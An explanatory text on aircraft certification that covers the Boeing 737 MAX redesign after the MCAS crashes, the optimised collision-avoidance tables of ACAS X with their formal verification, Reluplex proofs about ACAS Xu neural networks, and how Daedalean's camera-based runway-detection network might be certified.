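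But the Board had assumed that those requirements were complete and final, so its clean result could not show that Boeing had specified the right behaviour. A month later, a simulator test revealed that Boeing had left out a protection.

### Five bits at once

A computer stores information as bits, each either 0 or 1. A particle produced by cosmic rays can strike a chip and flip a bit, which can make correct software give a wrong output even when its inputs are correct. Designers of critical aircraft electronics must allow for this, and certification normally includes tests for it.

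*Newly stringent tests spur major software change for 737 Max* (Gates, 2019) describes tests in June 2019 in which three FAA pilots flew 33 scenarios in a Boeing simulator, with five bits in the flight control computer flipped at once. The testers chose the bits with the two crashes in mind, to create the worst combinations of failures.

In one scenario, the first bit falsely indicated to the computer that MCAS was active. This disabled a switch that normally stops the stabiliser when the pilot pulls the column against it. The second bit made the stabiliser push the nose down, and the other three bits caused further complications. MCAS never activated, but the pilots faced much the same emergency as the crews who had crashed.

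The pilots recovered by following the standard procedure, but they thought the recovery had taken too long. FAA guidelines assume that a pilot starts to respond within one second when flying by hand and within three seconds on autopilot. The pilots flew the scenario again and deliberately waited before responding. One of them failed to recover. An FAA source told Gates that this pilot represented a typical airline captain, while the other two were engineering test pilots.

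Boeing had graded the failure as major. After the test it became catastrophic, two grades higher, as The Air Current pointed out. A design may rely on the crew to deal with a major failure, but the single-failure rule applies to a catastrophic one. (The Air Current also reported that the processor had become overwhelmed with data, an account that Gates's source called inaccurate.)

With one loss among three pilots, the true failure rate for airline crews could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 90%. But to reject the design, the FAA only needed to know whether safety depended on a quick reaction, and the second run was good evidence that it did.

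### How improbable was the fault?

Nobody in the dispute thought the fault was likely. A person familiar with the tests told Gates that it had never happened in 200 million flight hours on older 737s with the same computer. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, could not imagine the combination occurring in reality. Dwight Schaeffer, a former senior manager in Boeing's electronics business, called five independent bit flips extremely improbable. But the person who cited the 200 million hours also said that "we cannot prove it can't happen", so the design had to account for it.

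The service record is too short to show that the failure rate meets the usual limit for a catastrophic failure. At 99% confidence, 200 million hours without a failure show only that the rate is below about one in 43 million hours, which is 23 times that limit. The record also comes from older 737s, which have no MCAS, so a flipped bit could not disable their column switches in this way.

The improbability of five particular bits flipping together is also less decisive than it sounds. In an invented example, 1,000 bits matter and a fault flips five of them at random. The chance of hitting exactly the five in the test is about 1 in 8 trillion. But if flipping the first two were enough to endanger the aircraft, any fault that flipped those two and three others would endanger it, and the chance would rise to about 1 in 50,000. Other pairs that nobody tested could also be dangerous.

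Schaeffer's word "independent" matters even more, because five unrelated bit flips would have a negligible probability of happening together. The testers treated the five flips as one fault because a single cause might produce them all. A defective chip might also corrupt certain bits much more often than others, so there was no sound way to calculate the probability of the combination.

A literal demand to prove that something cannot happen would rule out every aircraft. The single-failure rule instead lets an applicant assume that the fault happens and show that the aircraft survives it. Lemme and Schaeffer were probably right that the exact combination in the test was implausible, but that does not justify using the rule's narrow exception for implausible failures. The combination represented a wider group of computer faults that could move the stabiliser, and the design relied on the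 pilots to deal with those. Despite his doubts about the scenario, Lemme was "overjoyed" by the redesign that followed.

### Two computers that check each other

One standard remedy would have been to let a second processor in the same computer check the first. Boeing chose a larger change. Since the 1980s, the 737's automatic trim, which adjusts the stabiliser, had used only one of the aircraft's two flight control computers on each flight and switched to the other on the next. In the new design, both work on every flight:

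1. The operating computer calculates a command for the stabiliser. The standby computer repeats the calculation with the same data.
2. Each computer compares the commands that both are sending with its own calculation.
3. A counter goes up while they disagree and down while they agree. If the disagreement adds up to one second, the computer that detected it takes control and blocks the other's commands.

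MCAS moves the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so a false command could move it about a quarter of a degree before the other computer intervened, compared with 2.5 degrees for the largest MCAS command.

The comparison between the two computers protects against a hardware fault in one of them. It cannot detect wrong data from a sensor, because both computers use the same data, so Boeing still needed the check between the vanes. It also does not protect against a mistake in software that both computers share. Boeing and its supplier, Collins Aerospace, relied on design assurance at level A, the strictest level, to guard against such mistakes.

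The new safeguard caused problems. During a development flight, a warning light came on because the two computers had received slightly different data. To bring their calculations closer together, Boeing let the standby computer use one of the operating computer's signals directly. A fault could corrupt that signal, so Boeing added another monitor to check it. Boeing also added a test of the switches that block a faulty computer, run at power-up and after every landing, because a broken switch could otherwise go unnoticed until the crew needed it.

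Claims Journal reported other difficulties in late 2019. John Hansman, an aeronautics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), noted that a wire connecting the computers might allow a short circuit in one to disable the other. Lemme thought the number of test scenarios might grow from ten to a hundred. Boeing had hoped for approval in October 2019. But according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the first round of failure tests on the new design did not end until November, and the final evaluation ended in August 2020.

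The FAA, EASA and Transport Canada jointly audited the new software in four stages, and the companies had to resolve the findings of each audit before the next one. The Board concluded that Collins had barely changed how it verified its code, and that the main improvements had come from a deeper safety assessment, which led Boeing to change the requirements.

The wider review also found a fault unrelated to MCAS. Some of the wires that controlled the stabiliser ran so close together that a short circuit could have moved the stabiliser. A 2007 rule that applied to the MAX, but not to earlier 737s, required more separation. The violation went unnoticed during the first certification, and Boeing had to reroute wires in 12 areas of the aircraft.

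### Whether the MAX can fly safely without MCAS

A disagreement in either comparison shuts something off. When the FAA invited public comments on the changes, relatives of people killed in the Ethiopian crash and other commenters asked how the MAX could still be safe and compliant after losing MCAS if it needed MCAS to meet the rules.

The FAA answered in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) that an aircraft must meet every handling rule when all its systems work, but after a failure it only has to be able to continue flying and land safely. A twin-engine airliner that has lost an engine gets the same allowance. Without MCAS, the column feels lighter at angles of attack that normal flights should never reach, but the pilot can still lower the nose by pushing the column forward.

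This is a good answer as long as losing MCAS is harmless. The FAA relied on tests as well as the argument. Boeing and FAA pilots examined how the aircraft stalls with MCAS on and off, and found that it met the rules both ways.

### The Board's demands

The Board found the new design safe on condition that Boeing and the FAA completed 11 tasks before the MAX returned to service. Most of the tasks concerned checklists and training. Three of the Board's technical criticisms were about the reliability of Boeing's analysis.

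First, Boeing had calculated the probabilities in its MCAS fault trees inconsistently, which can badly distort the result. If engineers give the same failure a probability of 10⁻⁵ in one branch and 10⁻⁶ in another, at least one branch is wrong by a factor of three or more. Boeing had supplied the trees as drafts and was still editing them. The Board accepted the final safety assessment, dated August 25, 2020.

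The Board also found that Boeing's main safety assessment had not formally considered the spoilers, hinged panels on the wings that reduce lift. A spoiler failure combined with a trim or computer failure might make the nose harder to control. Boeing replied that it had covered such combinations in a separate analysis, which started from individual failures and worked up to their effects. Boeing also had aerodynamic data but had not submitted them as evidence of compliance.

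The Board asked for a check that started from loss of control and worked down to everything that could contribute to it. An analyst who instead works up from a list of failures can miss a combination that is not on the list. After a meeting in September 2019, Boeing wrote a document explaining how its assessments of the aircraft and its systems fit with the analysis of individual failures, and the Board accepted the document.

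The third criticism concerned two earlier design mistakes that Boeing's and Collins's checks had missed. One was in a monitor meant to guard against a runaway stabiliser at low altitude. The other affected an alert that tells pilots when the two vanes disagree. Boeing had intended the alert for every MAX, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge.

The Board wanted the root causes of these mistakes as well as corrections, because without knowing the causes it could not tell whether similar errors remained in MCAS.

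Boeing supplied both analyses in 2019, and the Board accepted them. These failures had left written records that investigators could follow, which the burned 787 batteries had not. But the Board's public report does not give the causes, so outsiders cannot judge how widely Boeing searched for related mistakes.

### What the simulator could not reproduce

The Board did its own flying in Boeing's engineering simulator. The simulator has a fixed cockpit and could not reproduce the noise of a real flight or all the physical sensations that pilots use as cues.

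The resistance of the trim wheels was also unrealistic. Pilots turn these wheels by hand to move the stabiliser when the electric trim is off, and air pressure on the tail can make them very stiff. On the Ethiopian flight, the first officer tried to trim by hand and said it was not working. According to Boeing's figures, turning the wheels could take more than 50 pounds of force. FAA rules set no numerical limit and forbid only designs that demand exceptional strength.

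To fill this gap, Boeing predicted the forces by simulation, checked the predictions in flight tests, and measured how hard pilots could push on a mock-up of the wheels. FAA pilots also tested the wheels in flight. Together, these results were much better evidence than the simulator alone, and the Board accepted them.

A crew's surprise is hard to reproduce in a simulator. Boeing's original safety analysis estimated how likely crews were to mishandle a trim problem. The Board thought the estimate might have looked reasonable to anyone who had watched pilots in a simulator, but after the accidents it appeared optimistic. The FAA therefore concluded that safe flight must not depend on how quickly a crew reacts to a stabiliser failure.

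In December 2019 four airline crews flew simulated emergencies without being told what actions to take. Each crew faced at least four of seven scenarios. In some, a computer sent a false trim command and wrongly triggered the monitor that was supposed to catch such commands. The trials could reveal a confusing alert or an impractical checklist, but four crews were too few to show that mistakes were rare. If one crew in ten would mishandle an emergency, there would still be about a two-thirds chance that all four crews handled it correctly.

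### Demands from other authorities

EASA, Transport Canada and Brazil's aviation authority made their own decisions about the MAX, although much of their work overlapped with the FAA's. Boeing had to satisfy them with both the redesign and its explanation of it. Claims Journal reported that FAA and EASA officials were frustrated at a meeting in the summer of 2019 because Boeing's account of the changes lacked detail. In November the two agencies ordered Boeing and Collins to revise an incomplete audit document. Boeing said it had used the same format as in the past and that the regulators now wanted a different one.

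Existing guidance did not cover the force needed to turn the trim wheels, so EASA wrote a review item on it, which Boeing followed in producing its evidence.

Pilot training requirements became stricter during the review. The Board at first agreed that a computer-based course would be enough. In September 2020 the FAA and the other three authorities evaluated the training with airline pilots of varied experience and concluded that MAX pilots needed sessions in a full flight simulator.

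The authorities differed most clearly over the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. A faulty vane can set it off falsely, and it may then continue for the rest of the flight. Some foreign authorities suggested letting pilots silence it by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA agreed that less noise would be desirable, but the Board warned that pulling a breaker could have unintended effects and advised basing the decision on the severity of the false alarm. The FAA classified the false alarm as major, citing simulator tests and experience with similar failures on older 737s, and so did not require a way to silence it. EASA and Transport Canada cleared the aircraft in January 2021 and let crews pull the breaker.

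The American position has since changed. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) describes an FAA plan under which, by October 2029, existing MAX aircraft must have both a way to silence stall and overspeed warnings and a system to deal with false angle-of-attack readings. Newly certificated 737s must meet these requirements from October 2027.

### Boeing's certificates under the stricter rules

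The deadlines follow from the FAA's approval of the MAX 10, the largest version, on October 20, 2026. The MAX 10 was the first airliner the FAA certified under the full requirements of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, a 2020 law that added requirements for safety assessments and for studies of how crews interact with a design. Boeing reported nearly 1,000 test flights for the MAX 10. Shortly before approval, the FAA considered a software problem with automated navigation during some missed approaches and decided that it was not a safety concern. Vasile (2026), in *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*, expects deliveries to begin in 2027.

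The FAA approved the smaller MAX 7 on August 3, 2026, after a certification programme that began in 2018 (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7*, 2026). The agency first required updated flight-control software, better cockpit alerts and a new engine anti-ice system that would not overheat (ABC News, *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight*, 2026).

These eight years are a poor measure of how much stricter the FAA had become, because other factors also contributed to the delay. Boeing had technical problems to solve, and its head of commercial aircraft also cited the pandemic and the move to new certification processes. Reuters' *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker* (2026) mentions the further scrutiny of Boeing's factories after a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in January 2024.

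When the 737 MAX returned to service, the FAA kept the job of inspecting each new MAX and issuing its airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing these certificates on its behalf for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. This did not let Boeing approve its own designs. In August 2026 the FAA said its inspectors would also stay in Boeing's factories.

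The 777X, a new version of the 777, had still not been approved in late 2026. In July, Aviation Week's *Boeing 737-7 And -10 Certification Looms As 777-9 Tests Continue* described its programme as near completion. But in September Boeing announced another delay because the aircraft's General Electric engines were still awaiting certification, according to the German article *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*. By late November another delay was coming, according to Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?*.

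## ACAS X: collision-avoidance advice computed by optimisation

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. A computer used optimisation to compute the advice and stored it in a table. Boeing's engineers wrote the rules that MCAS follows, so a reviewer could ask whether each one was right, but ACAS X has no such rules for most of its decisions.

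Engineers wrote the rules of ACAS X's predecessor, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), by hand. Katz, Moss and colleagues, some of whom helped to develop ACAS X, explain the main steps in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If the aircraft would pass too close, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting after five seconds to give the pilot time to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical space. It then gives the mildest advice in that direction that still leaves enough space.

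Many other rules deal with poor sensor data and changes of advice. In simulations, TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and their pilots obeyed. It works less well when pilots do something its rules weren't designed for. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew followed a controller's instructions to descend despite TCAS advice to climb. The other crew followed TCAS advice to descend, and the aircraft collided. Engineers later changed the rules for that situation, but the effects of any change are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis. TCAS also gives more needless alerts as traffic grows.

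### How the computer fills the table

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the new method. Designers supply a model of how the aircraft are likely to move and a penalty for each outcome, high for a near-collision and low for an alert. A procedure called dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in every situation.

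In an invented example, an aircraft will meet an intruder in two steps' time. The intruder flies level, and the aircraft's height relative to it comes in whole levels. The designers assume the following:

- Without advice, the aircraft stays at its level half the time, and drifts up one level or down one level a quarter of the time each.
- After "climb" or "descend", it moves one level in that direction 80% of the time and otherwise stays where it is.
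- Each piece of advice costs 10, and being at the intruder's level when they meet costs 1,000.

The computer starts one step before the meeting. At the intruder's level, giving no advice has an average cost of 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, while "climb" costs 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 210. One level above, no advice costs 250 and "climb" only 10. The computer records the cheaper choices and uses their costs for the step before. One level above with two steps left, it compares:

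- no advice: 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 210 + 0.25 × 0 = 57.5
- "climb": 10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 12

| Height relative to the intruder | Two steps left | One step left |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels above | No advice (2.5) | No advice (0) |
| One level above | Climb (12) | Climb (10) |
| Same level | Climb or descend (60) | Climb or descend (210) |

The table is mirrored for positions below the intruder. An aircraft two levels above the intruder with two steps left might drift closer, but waiting is the better choice because a later "climb" would still prevent a collision.

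If the designers raise the penalty for giving advice from 10 to 150, the table changes. One level above with two steps left, the total penalty is 162.5 for waiting and 180 for "climb", so the table gives no advice. The chance of a collision from that position rises from zero to 5%. That risk follows from the penalties rather than from a rule someone wrote, so a reviewer has to challenge the penalties and the model as well as the finished table.

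The real table for climbs and descents uses the relative altitude, both vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally, and the previous advice. In 2012 an ordinary desktop computer could compute the table in about ten minutes. Because sensors are imperfect, once a second ACAS X averages the table's values over the positions the aircraft might be in, weighted by probability.

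Some results look odd. In a simplified version that Katz and colleagues show, the table gives no advice seconds before a collision, because by then neither climbing nor descending would help. Optimisation produced that entry, so a reviewer cannot ask anyone why they chose it. But the table is finite, unlike a pilot's judgement, so a reviewer with enough computing power can check every entry.

### Encounters built from radar data

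The FAA led the development of ACAS X and helped pay for the work that challenged it. Most of the evidence came from simulation. Researchers collected nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, picked out the close encounters, and fitted a statistical model to them. One part of the model describes how encounters begin, and the other describes how speeds, turns and climbs change from moment to moment. The model can generate any number of new encounters that resemble the recorded ones.

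The main measure is the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, report results for a late prototype:

| Measure | Simulated encounters | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions per 100,000 encounters, first set | 5,956,128 | 21.8 | 17.4 |
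| Near-collisions per 100,000 encounters, second set | 75,173,906 | 43.6 | 36.3 |
| Near-collisions per 100,000 encounters, third set | 100,000 | 4,106 | 1,873 |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 |
| Advice later reversed | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 |

With 75 million encounters, chance cannot explain the difference. But a wrong assumption about pilots would affect every encounter in the same way, so simulating more of them would not correct it, just as extra data on industrial cells could not have corrected Boeing's estimate for the 787 battery. The developers had also spent 15 months alternating between simulations and adjustments to the system, so they had partly selected for good results in similar simulations.

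Flight tests partly checked the simulator. The team flew 279 scripted encounters, which revealed several performance problems, and then flew the system around the United States for nine months. At the near-collision rate ACAS X had in the first set, 279 encounters would produce about 0.05 near-collisions, so these tests could show whether the models were realistic but not how often the system would fail.

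### A search for the likeliest failure

Random simulation spends nearly all its time on encounters that end safely. Lee and colleagues, who belonged to the validation team, used a learning algorithm to look for the others. It controlled the random numbers that determined how the simulated pilots flew when they had no advice to follow. After each run, it received a score with three parts:

1. a reward if the aircraft had a near-collision
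2. a penalty if they did not, larger the farther apart they had passed
3. the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of each step, which is higher for likelier behaviour.

The third part matters because any collision-avoidance system fails if a pilot swerves into another aircraft at the last moment. Developers learn more from a failure that could happen in ordinary flying.

The algorithm found a near-collision from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. These figures do not measure risk, because the team chose dangerous starting positions and the algorithm steered the pilots towards near-collisions. Failing to find a near-collision from a position also did not prove that the position was safe.

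Several failures involved bad timing. The system advised an aircraft to climb while it was above the intruder, but the two crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so the pilot then climbed towards the intruder from below. When three aircraft are involved, the system decides pair by pair which should climb and which should descend. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages and followed the same vertical rate, so they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS.

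The team also ran the two systems side by side from 2,700 starting positions. It found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. In some of the 28, ACAS X alerted the pilots later than TCAS did, which is part of how it avoids needless alerts. Lee and colleagues took the comparison as further support for ACAS X. That support is weak because a search for failures does not sample them fairly, but the comparison did show the developers what they were giving up for fewer alerts.

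### Safe regions

A proof can cover every encounter that meets its assumptions. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out a safe region for each piece of advice, the set of positions and speeds from which following it cannot lead to a near-collision.

Take "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", or 25 feet per second. Suppose that both aircraft are level at the same height and the pilot reacts at once. The model assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft reaches its climb rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. From then on, its height gain after *t* seconds is at least

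25*t* − 39 feet

The aircraft passes 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds, so the advice is safe if the intruder needs longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally. A stronger response only takes the aircraft higher.

Jeannin and colleagues derived general formulas of this kind and checked them with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof. They assumed perfect sensors, no turns, and an intruder that keeps a constant vertical speed. They then compared the formulas with the table in a 2015 prototype at 648,591,384,375 combinations of position, speed and previous advice. They counted a combination as a counterexample if the table's advice fell outside its safe region although some other advice would have been provably safe. They found about 15.6 billion counterexamples (2.4% of the total) with an immediate response and 15.2 billion (2.3%) with a three-second delay.

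Those percentages may be too low. The extended account, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), again reports about 15 billion, but says that this check covered only the cases with no advice already in force, about 196 billion. On that basis the share is nearly 8%.

One counterexample shows how the advice could create a danger. An aircraft was climbing at 50 feet per second towards an intruder 1,200 feet higher, which was descending at the same speed. They were 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second, so they would meet after about 22 seconds:

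- If the aircraft kept climbing, it would gain 1,111 feet while the intruder lost 1,111. The two would swap heights well before they met and pass 1,022 feet apart.
- The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed at once would level off after gaining about 155 feet. By then the intruder would be 89 feet above the aircraft's starting height, so they would pass only about 66 feet apart.

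The developers had independently found the same behaviour in their own simulations. They traced the fault mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table and began improving them.

Most counterexamples were less alarming, because the proof assumed that the pilot would follow the first advice forever, whereas ACAS X often starts gently and strengthens its advice later. When Jeannin and colleagues tested counterexamples in the full system, later advice resolved many of them. The team therefore proved a second set of formulas that allowed for one correction. This reduced the counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly pilots reacted and how sharply they manoeuvred. The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores. The team also turned counterexamples into test encounters for the developers.

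Checking every entry in the table does not check all the advice ACAS X can give. For a position between two entries, the system blends their values, and the resulting advice can differ from the advice at either entry. Suppose that "climb" has a penalty of 0 at one entry and 10 at the next, "descend" has 10 and 0, and "level off" has 4 at both. Halfway between them, climbing and descending each have a penalty of 5, so the system chooses "level off", which was the best choice at neither entry. The comparison also left out adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, such as those for nearby ground. A later proof, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), treats the encounter as a game between the two aircraft, because earlier analyses had severely restricted what the intruder could do.

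### From prototype to standard

On September 20, 2018, the American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. RTCA's committees include manufacturers, aircraft operators and unions for pilots and controllers, so people outside the FAA also judged the system, which the FAA had sponsored. RTCA publishes the standard for the airliner version as DO-385A, and the FAA's order TSO-C219 sets out how to build equipment that meets it.

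The standard includes the decision logic as program code. A manufacturer therefore has to show only that its equipment implements the standard correctly and works once installed, without arguing again that the advice is good. In 2025 the rules still required TCAS, and Katz and colleagues expect it to operate alongside ACAS X for a long time.

### Replacing a table with 45 neural networks

Drones often cannot climb as quickly as airliners, so ACAS Xu, the version for drones, also advises turns. Its table for turns took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

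Each network contains 300 units called ReLUs. A ReLU multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It passes on the sum if the sum is positive, and passes on zero otherwise. Nobody can list every answer, because the inputs vary continuously. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but it could still give a wrong answer for an input between two they had tested. The Canadian regulator had feared the same problem in the shutdown software at Darlington.

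In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues present a program of the same name that can close this gap. The principle is visible in an invented network with two ReLUs:

*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1)

To prove that *y* never exceeds 1, consider which units are on:

| First unit | Second unit | When it happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | *x* below 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | *x* from 0 to 1 | *x*, so at most 1 |
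| On | On | *x* above 1 | *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1 |
| Off | On | Never | None |

Three cases cover infinitely many inputs because the network is a linear formula within each case. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of "on" and "off", or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It searches for an input that would break the property, and if none exists, the property holds. The search at first allows some units to have inconsistent values, then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only when repeated repairs fail. Reluplex also narrows the range of values each unit can take, which often shows that a unit must be on or must be off. In the example, both units must be on if *x* is between 2 and 5, so neither needs splitting.

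The team checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Two properties: with the intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
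| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Unfinished for 1 network | Not given |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

The completed checks took about ten days of computing in total. The check of the last property in the table found an input for which the network's output differed from that of the original table. Simulations had already shown such a difference, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

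The researchers decided, however, that the behaviour behind the 35 failures of the second property was acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn even when the intruder is far away. The mistake was therefore in the property, and a proof could not have shown this.

Another limit is that Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. The team checked that the rounding errors stayed small, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result. The team also tested whether small changes to an input could alter the advice, but only around five chosen points in one network. It could prove a similar property for all inputs at once only on smaller networks.

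None of the ten properties covers whether a drone will avoid a collision. That depends on a closed loop, because each turn changes the situation the networks assess next. A network might advise "weak left" and then, from the new position, "weak right". Each could be reasonable alone, but a drone that kept alternating would fly almost straight at the intruder. The Reluplex team suggested combining its method with safe regions like those of Jeannin and colleagues to prove that following the advice avoids collisions. Those regions cover climbs and descents, so someone would first have to derive new ones for turns.

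Katz and colleagues credit this work with helping to start the field of neural-network verification, which researchers have since applied to other safety-critical systems. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. Other researchers are trying to do without the networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) shrinks the tables by storing them as diagrams of yes-or-no decisions.

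Faster solvers can finish more proofs, but people still have to decide which properties to prove. If nobody writes a property about an intruder overtaking from behind, a network could pass all ten checks and still give bad advice in that situation. Engineers can write that property for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For a network that takes camera images, they would have to define "an aircraft behind" in terms of pixels.

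## A neural network that finds the runway

A pilot who lands by eye judges from the shape of the runway whether the aircraft is too high, too low or off to one side. The Swiss company Daedalean built a system that does this for small private aircraft, using a camera and neural networks. The system could also serve as a backup when satellite navigation fails or is jammed.

Daedalean studied how an authority might approve such systems in three research projects, none of which was an application for approval. The first, with EASA, ended in 2020 and used the landing system as its example. The second, also with EASA, ended in 2021 and dealt with a system that spots other aircraft. The third, with the FAA, returned to landing and included test flights. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the third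 project in detail. Daedalean produced that report, so it is the developer's account.

The system works in four steps:

1. A camera takes six 12-megapixel pictures a second, and a neural network looks for runways in each.
2. Software cuts out the area around the chosen runway and shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels. A second network estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline, and how uncertain each number is.
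3. An ordinary program looks up the runway's real width in a database and calculates the aircraft's position from the outline.
4. Another ordinary program, a filter, combines successive positions to smooth out errors.

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, suits the last two steps. It runs into trouble with the networks.

### Where the software standard stops working

Under DO-178C, engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out and to the tests that check them. They must also show that every piece of code has a requirement. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain why engineers cannot trace requirements this way in a neural network. Engineers can write the requirement "find the outline of the runway", but they cannot break it down into smaller requirements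 that each match some part of the network. Daedalean's second network has more than two million parameters, which were all adjusted together during training, and no single parameter represents the edge of a runway.

The standard's measure of thorough testing is how much of the code the tests exercise. This measure is also meaningless for a neural network, because the network performs much the same arithmetic on every picture, so a single picture can exercise all of the code.

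Nobody can list all the inputs either. A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible pictures has more than 118,000 digits. Almost all of them are noise, but nobody can write down a rule that picks out the ones showing a runway, which is why engineers use a network. Proofs like those about the small ACAS Xu networks also need such a rule, because someone has to state the property to prove.

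### Requirements for pictures

EASA and Daedalean proposed to put much of the discipline that DO-178C applies to code into the data instead. EASA calls this learning assurance. It starts with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work:

| Condition | Limit for the landing system |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles |
| Angle of descent | 2.5 to 8 degrees |
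| Sideways deviation | Less than 5 degrees |
| Visibility | At least 4 km |
| Sun | More than 5 degrees above the horizon |
| Runway | Hard surface, visible markings, listed in the database |

Engineers turn these limits into requirements for the pictures, including ranges for brightness, contrast and sharpness. They can then trace a requirement to a set of pictures, though not to code.

The rest of the method is called the W-shaped process. Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft systems as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. The W adds a second V for the trained part. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, set out the steps, which are roughly these:

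1. Engineers collect and label three separate sets of pictures, for training, validation and testing.
2. Before training, they choose how to measure errors and how small the errors must be.
3. They train candidate networks and use the validation pictures to choose one.
4. They measure the chosen network's errors on the test pictures, which played no part in its development.
5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and check it again, because the conversion can change its answers.
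6. They verify that the pictures really matched the requirements and that nobody used the test set for training.

Labelling needs as much care as programming. Daedalean's staff marked the runway by hand in more than 200,000 pictures, spending about 20 seconds on each. If they had all placed the near end of the runway slightly too far forward, the network would have learned the same mistake. The tests would not have revealed it, because they compare the network's output with the same labels. Daedalean therefore had its developers inspect a random sample from each batch, which they could accept or reject but not correct.

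Balduzzi and colleagues also looked for gaps in the data. They divided the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 boxes and found that about 700 contained at least one picture. Most of the empty boxes represented dangerous positions, such as a steep approach far to one side. Pilots are reluctant to collect data in these positions, but a pilot who ended up in one might badly need correct guidance. The pictures also included no desert backgrounds and too little bad weather.

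Engineers can also check which parts of a picture the network uses. Daedalean blurred one small square at a time and recorded how far the calculated position moved. Blurring the runway's edges and corners or the horizon had the most effect. This was reassuring, because a network that relied on a nearby hangar would fail at other airports. But a network can use the right parts of the picture and still calculate the wrong position.

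### How many pictures a claim needs

The reason for keeping a test set apart is statistical. Suppose that engineers count an answer as wrong if it misses the true outline by more than some fixed amount. They test *n* pictures, chosen independently from the conditions in which the system will work. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by ε or more is at most

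2*e*^(−2*n*ε²)

This is a simple example of a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a network can perform on new pictures than on the ones its developers tested it on. To get within one percentage point, with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, engineers set ε to 0.01 and solve 2*e*^(−0.0002*n*) = 0.000001, which gives about 73,000 pictures.

| Precision of the error rate | One-in-a-million doubt | One-in-a-billion doubt |
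|---|---|---|
| Within 1 percentage point | 73,000 pictures | 107,000 pictures |
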